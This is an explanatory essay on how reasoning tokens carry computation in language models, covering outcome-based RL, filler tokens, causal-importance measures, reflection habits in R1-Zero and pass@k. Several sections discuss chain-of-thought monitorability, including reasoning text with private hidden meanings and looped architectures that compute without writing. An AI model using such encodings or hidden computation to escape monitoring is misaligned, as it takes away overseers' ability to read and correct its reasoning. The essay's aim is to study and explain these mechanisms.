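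The pretrained agent learned this task much faster when it could output letters. One trained agent output A and walked to the lower right, then output B and walked to the upper left. The letters triggered skills it already had, in an order it had not practised as a task. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, whether or not they could output letters.

A pretrained agent whose letters the researchers had blocked also began to learn, though much more slowly. After two or three moves down in a row, it tended to continue towards the lower right corner, so ordinary moves could trigger the same skill as the letters. In this agent, as in a language model, the whole history affects the next choice, so an environment action can partly serve the function of a thought.

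Letters made up about 30% of the successful agent's steps at first and settled at about 15%, or roughly two per episode. Unlike the agent in the corridor, this agent was still thinking at the end of the run. Walking the whole route without letters would have earned a higher discounted return, but the agent did not learn to do so.

### A thought helps a policy that falls short without it

How useful a thought action is depends on what the policy would do without it. Using a step to switch thought states helps the corridor agent only while its ordinary policy moves it the wrong way. The totals help only a model that can't add five numbers at once. The same token can therefore help one model but not another, or stop being useful as training progresses.

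On some tasks, training cannot remove the need to think before answering. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a network sees the scrambled links of two chains and has to name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The paper proves, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a fixed number of layers can't solve this reliably in one step once the chains are long enough. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing out the points along the chain one at a time. A lookup table could give every answer immediately, but no setting of the network's parameters reproduces that table, so the best policy available to the network includes the intermediate steps.

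An outcome reward can also provably teach the one-layer network to do this, under two conditions. The network must start with a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards, which agrees with Hanna and Corrado's emphasis on the starting policy. The training problems must also include enough easy cases that begin near the end of a chain. Without these, the network's behaviour hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Qwen2.5-3B, a real language model, was tested on systems of equations. It reached 52.9% accuracy on the hardest problems after training on those alone, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones.

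The reward in the chain task does not penalize length, so a network that wandered back and forth for a long time could score almost as well as one that went straight to the end. The trained network still took the direct route, probably because each extra step risked a jump to the other chain, after which its answer was no better than chance. When longer reasoning gives a model more chances to go wrong, the risk of error acts much like a discount factor, even if the training objective doesn't include one.

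### Does reasoning shrink as skill grows?

If the usefulness of reasoning depends on the policy's limits, reasoning should become shorter when a model learns to do without it. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*. They trained several language models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, common-sense questions and multiple-choice questions about code, rewarding only the correct answer. The reasoning grew longer as accuracy improved, then shrank while accuracy levelled off. They also report that the trained models kept their performance with reasoning switched off, and they compare the reasoning to scaffolding that a learner eventually outgrows.

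The evidence for this curve is fairly limited. Training lasted 100 iterations and the team checked the models every 50, which leaves few points to show a rise and a fall. The results section gives no accuracy figures for the comparison with reasoning switched off. The tasks were also short enough that a network might learn to answer them directly, which would not be true of the long chains that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied.

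The models seem to have lost some generality as their reasoning got shorter. When Singh and colleagues tested a model on benchmarks it had not trained on, its performance began to fall quickly at about the time its reasoning started to shrink. Ordinary forgetting during narrow training could produce the same timing, so the shorter reasoning may not have caused the loss. Still, the result suggests that a model can stop needing written steps on one task without getting better at others.

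Other results don't all follow the same curve. R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes longer output as a common side effect of reinforcement learning. But *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such training often makes responses much shorter even without a length penalty, particularly in its early stages. Singh and colleagues saw reasoning grow in those stages. Some of the early shortening may have little to do with skill, because long responses often contain endless repetition or detours, and a model can save many tokens by dropping them.

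*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) finds that larger and better models within each of three model families settle on shorter reasoning under reinforcement learning, and that harder tasks call for longer reasoning. Changing the training algorithm made little difference. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its formula, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to how much of the task's complexity the model captures in its internal states.

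These results suggest that the useful length of reasoning depends on how much harder a problem is than those the model can solve without writing. R1-Zero was still learning to solve problems that had been beyond it, and more writing could help with those. A model that has mastered a narrow set of easy problems can write less, but it may not, because an undiscounted outcome reward does little to remove unnecessary tokens, such as the largely unneeded analyses in the loan task.

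### Moves that simplify the player's own thinking

In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) described a similar kind of action in people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and slides falling shapes to fill complete rows. They distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to the goal, from epistemic actions, which are physical moves that mainly make the player's own thinking easier by reducing memory load, mental steps or the risk of error.

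Before about 1% of drops, players slid the shape all the way to the wall and back. These extra moves don't help get the shape into position, but they let the player count columns from the wall. Players did this mostly before long drops, when columns are hard to judge by eye. Intermediate players usually dropped shapes from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 when they had checked against the wall.

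Rotating a shape can also save players mental work, and it can be quicker than imagining the turn. Players could turn a shape by 90 degrees in as little as a tenth of a second, while a pilot test with three players suggested that imagining the same turn takes around a second.

Kirsh and Maglio propose that theories of planning should pair each physical state with a state of the player's information. When a player moves a shape to the wall and back, the shape ends up where it started, but the player has learned something. Hanna and Corrado's pairs of environment and thought states have the same structure. Kirsh and Maglio also conclude that one can't judge the value of an epistemic action without knowing how the player thinks. Rotating a shape might save one player a second of imagining the rotation, but it is useless to another who recognizes the shape immediately.

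Researchers disagree about whether such moves fade with practice. Two years later, Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, followed two beginners for about 20 hours each. In one of them, the share of shapes that received unnecessary turns rose from 4% to 7%. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 59 players over a much wider range of skill. By their loosest criteria, these moves became more common with skill among the weaker players, then declined until the best players hardly used them. They estimate that the two beginners were still near the bottom of this range after 20 hours. If so, both results could be part of the same rise and fall. However, the loose criteria also count slips and changes of plan, and their version of the game showed the whole shape from the start, which ruled out one of the moves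 Kirsh and Maglio had described.

A player who turns a shape while most of it is still hidden above the screen can identify it up to 0.3 seconds sooner. The turn gives the player a fact about the game that they could not have worked out. A reasoning token can only draw out what the question and the model's training already contain, so it is more like turning a shape to avoid having to imagine it turned.

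Even writing a running total is only partly like turning a piece in Tetris. When a player presses the key, the game turns the piece and always gets it right. A model has to compute the total itself, and if it writes 8699 instead of 8599, it continues from the wrong number. In the addition experiment, the researchers computed the totals, which made them more like a turn in Tetris than like reasoning that a model writes for itself.

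## How written tokens carry a computation forward

When a model writes 8599 as a running total, the next pass through the network can add to 8599 without working it out again. This helps because one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row.

### The steps in one pass

A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers, for each token in the text. A stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. If $h_t^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

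$$h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Each layer computes its vector at a given position from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. Within one pass, a chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, which was 96 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. A longer text gives the network more vectors to compute with but doesn't raise this limit.

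Information can get from a model's later layers back to its earlier ones only through a written token. The top layer produces the probabilities, the program draws a token from them, and that token enters at the bottom layer on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this point and describes the reasoning text as a form of working memory. A 96-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can therefore perform up to about 9,700 layers of computation in sequence.

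In practice the chain is less efficient than that, because each token carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, far less than the vector used to choose it can hold. The model therefore has to divide its work at points where a few tokens can express the result. Adding several numbers suits this well, because each addition needs only the running total from the earlier ones.

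### A whiteboard in a room

Levy and colleagues call their account of reasoning tokens "State over Tokens". In computing, a state is the information a process must keep to continue. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard in a room where the solver's memory resets every ten seconds to what it was when they entered. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word.

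A sensible solver would write down intermediate results, but might do several calculations in one interval and write only the last result, or use private abbreviations. An observer who saw every word on the board could still miss calculations or misread the notes.

A state needs to contain only what the next step requires, and different calculations can lead to the same state. One model might add 5709 and 2890 digit by digit, and another might add 5700 and 2900 and subtract 1. Both write 8599, and the text doesn't record which method each used.

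Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and appears in many counting problems. The rule is

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A simple function could read the numbers written so far and append the next one. Given 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, it computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. It uses all five numbers but writes down only the sum, not the five products.

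Another function could write exactly the same sequence using a known shortcut, which here means multiplying 14 by 3. If someone changed the 5 on the board to a 6, the function that adds up products would get a wrong answer, while the shortcut would still give 42. So a reader can't tell from the written numbers alone which method a function used.

Levy and colleagues also describe a function that computes two numbers per call but writes only the second. Its board would show 1, 5 and 42, and it would have to recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them.

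In the last version, the function adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads. The board then shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and the function subtracts ten from the last number to give its answer. These numbers work just as well for the function, although an ordinary reader would think they were all wrong.

The shifted sequence shows that hidden meanings are possible, but it does not show that real models use them. In Hanna and Corrado's addition experiment, ordinary running totals made Qwen2.5-7B far more accurate. A model that read the totals with a private offset could not have benefited this much, so Qwen2.5-7B evidently used the numbers at face value.

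### Storing, steering and extra computation

Written tokens can store a result, such as a running total, or steer the model towards a recheck, as "Wait" can. A token can also help regardless of its content, because each additional position gives the network another set of vectors to compute with.

Experiments with filler tokens isolate this last effect. When Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the reasoning steps with dots, the dots did not help. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found tasks where dots did help. They trained a small transformer on problems such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list have a sum that ends in zero. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the transformer solved problems that it could not solve reliably when it had to answer immediately.

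The equation for the layers suggests why dots can help with this task. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples, and the network can check each one independently. Extra positions let it do more of these checks in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. This means they can't extend the chain of dependent steps, as following a long series of links requires.

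The network did not easily learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to include training examples that split the task into steps the network could carry out in parallel. When the written steps in the examples depended on one another instead, the network did not learn to benefit from the dots.

The older finding that filler tokens do nothing no longer holds for every model. Large models have since shown a modest benefit from filler, even when the experimenter hasn't trained them to use it. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition maths problems without letting it write out any reasoning, in a December 2025 post titled *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*. Putting irrelevant counting before the answer raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times helped by about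 the same amount.

For long calculations, the results stored in reasoning tokens must matter as well as the extra positions, because positions alone can't get past the limit on layers. If the tokens helped only by adding positions, outcome training might favour longer text, but it wouldn't affect which words the model wrote.

### What passes from one step to the next

Levy and colleagues claim that tokens are the only thing that persists between passes. The key-value cache seems to contradict this, because it stores information computed from the vectors at earlier positions so the program doesn't have to rerun the network on the whole text for every new token.

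In a standard transformer, the vectors at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. If a program deletes the cache and reruns the network on the same text, it gets the same vectors, apart from rounding differences. Levy and colleagues conclude that the cache carries no information beyond the tokens. For the same reason, a model assigns the same probabilities to the next token whether it wrote the preceding reasoning itself or a person typed it out word for word.

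The whiteboard analogy slightly understates what a transformer can use. The solver in the room starts each interval with only the words on the board, but a transformer can also use intermediate results from earlier positions that it never wrote down. If the middle layers compute at one position that a number is prime, higher layers at later positions can use that result. Any benefit from filler tokens depends on this access. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that each token adds a little computing capacity, whatever its content.

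Their argument about information also proves less than it seems to, because a model may need its reasoning text to find the answer even when that text adds no information. If the program always picks the most probable token, the question determines the entire reasoning text, so the text carries no information beyond the question, just as the cache carries none beyond the text.

The network can rebuild the cache from the text in a single pass, because it can process all the positions together. If it has only the question, it has to generate the text again, one token at a time. So although each step passes both the tokens and the cache to the next, in a standard transformer only the tokens can carry a computation beyond the depth of a single pass.

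### Finding the load-bearing tokens

A reasoning token is load-bearing if removing or altering it would change the answer. Researchers have looked for such tokens with several methods, and which tokens they find depends on the method.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of whole sentences in a distilled DeepSeek model's solutions to maths problems. They had the model continue 100 times from the point just before a sentence, then checked whether the final answers changed when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning there. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to influence the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

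One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which makes 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model was going to answer 20 until it wrote a sentence suggesting that it convert the number to decimal first. That sentence led the model to a method that exposed the mistake, even though the sentence contained no part of the answer.

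*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, looked at single tokens and measured their entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about what to write:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.06. Most positions in reasoning text have low entropy. The minority with high entropy includes many words where a solution can branch, such as "however" and "suppose".

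Applying reinforcement learning to only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well for Qwen3-8B as training on every token. For Qwen3-32B it worked better than training on every token, by 11 points on the 2025 AIME. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse. In these models, then, most of the benefit came from changing choices at points where the model might have continued in more than one way.

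To find stored results, an experimenter has to delete or change them, because resampling and entropy are not good tests for them. After "5709 + 2890 =", a capable model writes 8599 almost every time, so the entropy is close to zero and resampling produces the same total again. Both methods would make the number look unimportant, even though the model may be unable to finish the calculation without it.

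### Cutting the reasoning short on 40 tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used deletion to test how outcome training changes a model's dependence on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model then was to give the answer it had given after the full text. Their measure is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR:

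$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\left(p_k, p_T\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of that answer after $k$ reasoning tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer's probability is 90% throughout, CIR is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the rest, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

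The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns what a reader can get from the text. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. A text can pass this test without containing every step. It can also fail because it leaves out details given in the question, so a low SR doesn't always mean the reasoning was vague.

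For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can score. They chose tasks on which the model had some success but could still improve. Unlike R1-Zero, the model had learned to follow instructions before this training.

Outcome training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. When CIR was close to zero, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started to reason. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and then used them. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, its answers improved while its reasoning shrank to general plans.

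Cutting off the text also puts a model in an unfamiliar position, which may itself lower accuracy, as in the loan task. To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these copies scored about five percentage points higher on average than the models trained with reasoning. Where either measure was high, the models trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. This is stronger evidence than the truncation test alone that the model didn't need its reasoning on tasks where both measures were low.

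Some of this text may be left over from a time when it helped. But tasks that began with low scores also tended to end with low scores (rank correlation 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR), so the reasoning may never have helped much on some of them.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The examples did not include the final answers. The usual outcome training followed, with these approximate results:

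| Example solutions imitated first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples, but reached about 50–63% with larger sets of them. Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but outcome training had not produced a useful form of it when it started from the original model. This fits Hanna and Corrado's argument that training selects a thought only if the current policy already acts better after it.

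A reward can also directly favour answers that depend on the reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, the measures improved and accuracy stayed about the same. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that a training stage rewarding reasoning for being informative about the model's own output made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. In both methods, the reward depends partly on the reasoning, so it is no longer purely outcome-based.

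The ReasoningGym results come from small models and fairly short puzzles, many of which a model can learn to solve directly, so the proportions can't be applied to long mathematical proofs. CIR also doesn't separate the ways text can help, because cutting off reasoning removes its stored results, its influence on direction and its extra token positions at once.

### More computation before each token

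How much a model has to write depends on how much it can compute between tokens. This became a public controversy in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). An autumn article in the newsletter Understanding AI describes the technique as recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once before it produces a token.

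Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which makes eight steps instead of four. The looped network performs as many sequential steps as an eight-layer network, but it has fewer separate parameters in which to store knowledge.

Earlier research models had used the same idea. The Decoder's *Huginn* describes a 2025 model trained to repeat a central block between one and 64 times. In 2026, a German team compared a 12-layer model with a version that could repeat each layer up to three times. According to The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*, the looped version scored 22% higher on maths but barely improved on everyday knowledge. It also scored 6.4% higher on maths than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the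 same amount of computation. The models had only around 200 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how much a loop adds to a model like Astra.

Suppose a problem needs 1,000 sequential layers of work. A 100-layer model needs at least ten passes, so it has to write at least nine tokens before the pass that produces the answer. If loops double its depth to 200, it needs at least five passes and four intermediate tokens. With a depth of 1,000, it could answer without writing anything first. Similarly, the function in the Catalan example that writes only every other number does more work per call and writes less text.

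OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, the change is limited, and OpenAI could have achieved a similar increase by adding ordinary layers. The claim is OpenAI's own, and the company has not published these models' layer counts. Understanding AI reports that critics worry more about how much looping future models might use than about the present amount.

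The State over Tokens account still holds when a model runs an internal loop, as long as the loop ends before the model writes the next token. The network still computes that token from the text so far, and a program can still rebuild the cache from the text in one pass, although the loop makes the pass deeper. The model does more computation between tokens, so the tokens carry the computation forward less often.

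The account would not hold for a model that passed its final vector, instead of a written token, directly into the next step. Such a model could chain any number of steps without writing. Running the network once over the visible text would not restore its state. The model would have to repeat the hidden steps in order, just as an ordinary model given only the question has to write its reasoning again.

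Developers don't just loop a model for longer, partly because computing power is limited. Astral Codex Ten points out that, with a fixed computing budget, more computation for each token leaves room for fewer tokens. Training is another obstacle, because models learn to continue written reasoning from human text, but there is no comparable supply of internal vectors to imitate.

### Problems solved without reasoning tokens

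Astra does unusually well when it has to answer without written reasoning. In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, its odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if Fable solved 10% of a set of problems, Astra would solve about 49%, and if Fable solved 50%, Astra would solve about 90%.

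Looping may be only part of the explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help. They report separately that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

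Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models on the company's main test set. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the figure for recent models is below about 2.2.

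Better prediction plausibly improves immediate answers, because pretraining text contains many results without the working that led to them. To give the correct next token after "37 × 48 =", for example, a model has to do the whole multiplication in one forward pass. Lowering the loss on such text therefore means learning to do more computation in each pass.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between low perplexity and success without reasoning tokens, and argues that architectural changes can add to the effect. The correlation doesn't settle the cause, because developers often lower perplexity by building larger networks, which may also have more layers.

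Pretraining and architecture affect which reasoning tokens a model's computation depends on before any outcome-based training. Developers can also choose to rely more on written reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a relatively small model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a stronger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation to reach the same result.

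## Whether reward creates backtracking and self-checking or amplifies them

During training, R1-Zero began writing doubts, checks and new attempts into its reasoning, although DeepSeek had not rewarded any of these directly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as the model developing its own strategies under reward. Other researchers have found the same behaviors in base models, which suggests that reward mainly makes them more common.

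### Habits and the words that go with them

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines backtracking and verification and studies them in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model backtracks when its text contradicts an earlier step and replaces it, for instance by dropping 25 × 3 and trying 30 − 25. It verifies when its text compares a result with what the problem requires, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Reflection is a looser term, which Liu and colleagues use for revisiting a solution, questioning an assumption or considering another approach.

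Words such as "wait" are a poor guide to any of these habits. Liu and colleagues found that "wait" and "try again" often appeared where the model was not reflecting, so they left both out of their list of 15 phrases used to detect reflection. Even "check again" was a false positive in one response, where it described trying the next number in a series. They therefore also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each response, and relied on cases where the two methods agreed.

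GPT-4o-mini also made mistakes. One model, asked for the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500, tried 496, rejected it because it is not a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labeled this as reflection, and Liu's team disagreed. But checking 496 against the requirement counts as verification under Gandhi's definition. Figures for self-checking from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

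A model can also check its work without writing that it is doing so. Late in training, one model in Gandhi's experiments stopped writing whether each attempt had worked and tried combinations until it reached the target. A count of checking phrases would show less checking, although the model was still testing candidates.

### R1-Zero's learning curve

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0%.) Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, the model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

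To track reflection, DeepSeek counted ten words that three people had chosen. The list includes "mistake", "verify" and "wait", along with common words such as "but" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the training run, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning played a key role. But the responses also got longer. When Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero and its base model on MATH questions, R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters and the base model's 621, an eightfold difference. If DeepSeek counted words per response, the reflective words may not have become more frequent relative to response length. The rise of "wait" is harder to explain by length, because the word was almost absent at first.

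A change in the training setup may explain the timing of that rise. The word became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. DeepSeek attributes a jump in both score and length at that step to the higher limit. Under that limit, an attempt with a long recheck is less likely to be cut off and lose the reward. The rise and the new limit came too close together to tell whether the limit contributed to the rise.

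The "aha moment" is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. After "Wait, wait", the model returns to the equation with nested square roots and squares both sides again, repeating its first step. It does not identify an error or replace a step, so the published excerpt shows the start of a recheck but no backtracking in Gandhi's sense. The excerpt ends soon afterwards without an answer, so it is unknown whether the recheck helped.

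### Reflection before any reward

Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. They used R1-Zero's own prompt template and found a fair amount of reflection. In one response, while counting the numbers in Pascal's triangle, the model writes "awkward silence" as a stage direction, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It presumably learned to write this way from text on the web. The phrases also vary by model family. Llama models often write "think again", for example, while Qwen2.5 models tend to use phrases such as "double-check". Liu's team suspects that differences in pretraining data explain this.

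An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar account. It explains that the base model had seen a lot of reasoning in its pretraining data, so it could produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This is more modest than the main text, which describes the process as self-evolution.

R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this always helps. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled each 100 more times, and compared the attempts with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective attempts were no more accurate.

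That comparison could hide a benefit, because a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts go smoothly without reflection, and 54 of them end correctly. The other 40 go wrong partway, the model reflects in all of them, and reflection corrects 20. Attempts with reflection are then right only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the others, even though reflection has raised the total number of correct answers from 54 to 74. Liu's team also doesn't rule out that reflection helped R1-Zero explore during training, even if it no longer helps the finished model.

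They also found that the choice of prompt template can make reinforcement learning seem to add more than it does. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five maths benchmarks when they gave it the bare question, but only 7.9% with R1-Zero's template. Reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions raised the average to about 40% from either starting point. A team that began with the template would report a gain of about 32 points, though about 25 of those would only restore performance lost to the template.

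### Starting habits and the effect of reward

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a model's initial habits affect how much it improves with reward. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way for 250 steps. Both began with low scores. From about step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. Before any reward, Qwen had backtracked, checked its work, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama, and these were the four habits the team measured. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

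A difference between two models could have many causes, so the team changed Llama's habits directly. They trained Llama to imitate a small set of Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written under instructions to show the habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, this Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with only wrong solutions worked just as well. When Llama instead imitated empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens as long as the real examples, it ended at 30–35% accuracy. Neither correct solutions nor extra length can therefore explain the gain.

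The experiment changed only the starting habits and kept the reward the same, so it supports a causal claim, at least for small models and one puzzle. Yu and colleagues similarly found that the model did much better on eight hard tasks if it had imitated another model's reasoning before the reward training. Both results fit Hanna and Corrado's theorem about the starting policy.

Gandhi's team also looked for the habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical pretraining text, and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They then rewrote documents that did contain the habits as questions, thoughts and answers, totaling 8.3 million tokens, and continued Llama's pretraining on them. After that, reward training brought Llama to about Qwen's level. Reward training brought little improvement when the extra pretraining used the same amount of text with few such habits.

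### How reward multiplies a rare kind of text

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, explain how checking can become so common after training even if it is rare in the corpus, using a task simple enough to allow proofs. The model has to multiply a list of numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. The corpus contains short solutions, which give only the answer, and long ones, which write out the running products. For the list 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, a short solution is −1 and a long one is 1, −1, 1, 1, −1.

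In experiments with lists of 50 numbers, small transformers quickly learned to write correct long solutions, in which each running product depends on the previous one and a single new number. They did not learn to give the answer directly, so their short solutions were guesses. The share of long solutions in their output was about the same as the share in the corpus, $p$. When $p$ is 25%, a model that samples its tokens is therefore right 62.5% of the time, because its long solutions are always right and its short ones are right half the time.

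If the program always picks the most probable token, the same model scores only 50%. It begins by copying the first number in the list, which is how every long solution and half the short ones begin. It then has to continue or stop. Long solutions continue, and they make up a share $p$ of all solutions. Short ones with that beginning stop, and they make up $(1-p)/2$. The model continues only if

$$p > \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

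At 25%, it stops after one number and is right half the time by luck.

Suppose training now keeps only the correct attempts and has the model imitate them, as in the earlier "check" example. All the long attempts survive but only half the short ones, so the share of long solutions becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This raises the share of long solutions from 25% to 40% in one round and to 57% in the next, doubling the odds each time. After the first round the share is above a third, which is enough for a model that always picks the most probable token to write out the whole calculation. In the experiments, a few rounds of reinforcement learning raised such models' accuracy from chance to 100% and lengthened their responses from one number to 50. Next-token prediction alone had left them at chance after about ten million examples.

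Reward creates no new kind of solution here, but it can seem to produce a sudden discovery because accuracy jumps when a steadily rising probability crosses a threshold. The same effect may have contributed to the impression that "wait" emerged abruptly in R1-Zero, although DeepSeek evaluated the model by sampling, which would soften such a jump.

This account requires long solutions to be common enough for the model to sample some early in training. If one solution in a million were long, a model making 3,200 attempts per round would take about 300 rounds, on average, to write its first long solution, and the reward could not favour long solutions until then, although 19 doublings of their share would be enough to pass the threshold. The proof therefore requires that long solutions not become exponentially rarer as the lists grow. Tsilivis and colleagues also assume that real corpora contain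 good worked solutions to hard problems. Gandhi's survey gives this assumption some support for checking and backtracking, which it found to be uncommon but present.

### Solving more problems or solving them more often

If reward only amplifies abilities the base model already has, the trained model should not solve problems that the base model could never solve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

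Suppose a base model solves problem A in 60% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reward training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Average over both problems | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 31% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 59% | 50% |
| pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer. With enough attempts, though, the base model solves both problems and the trained model solves one.

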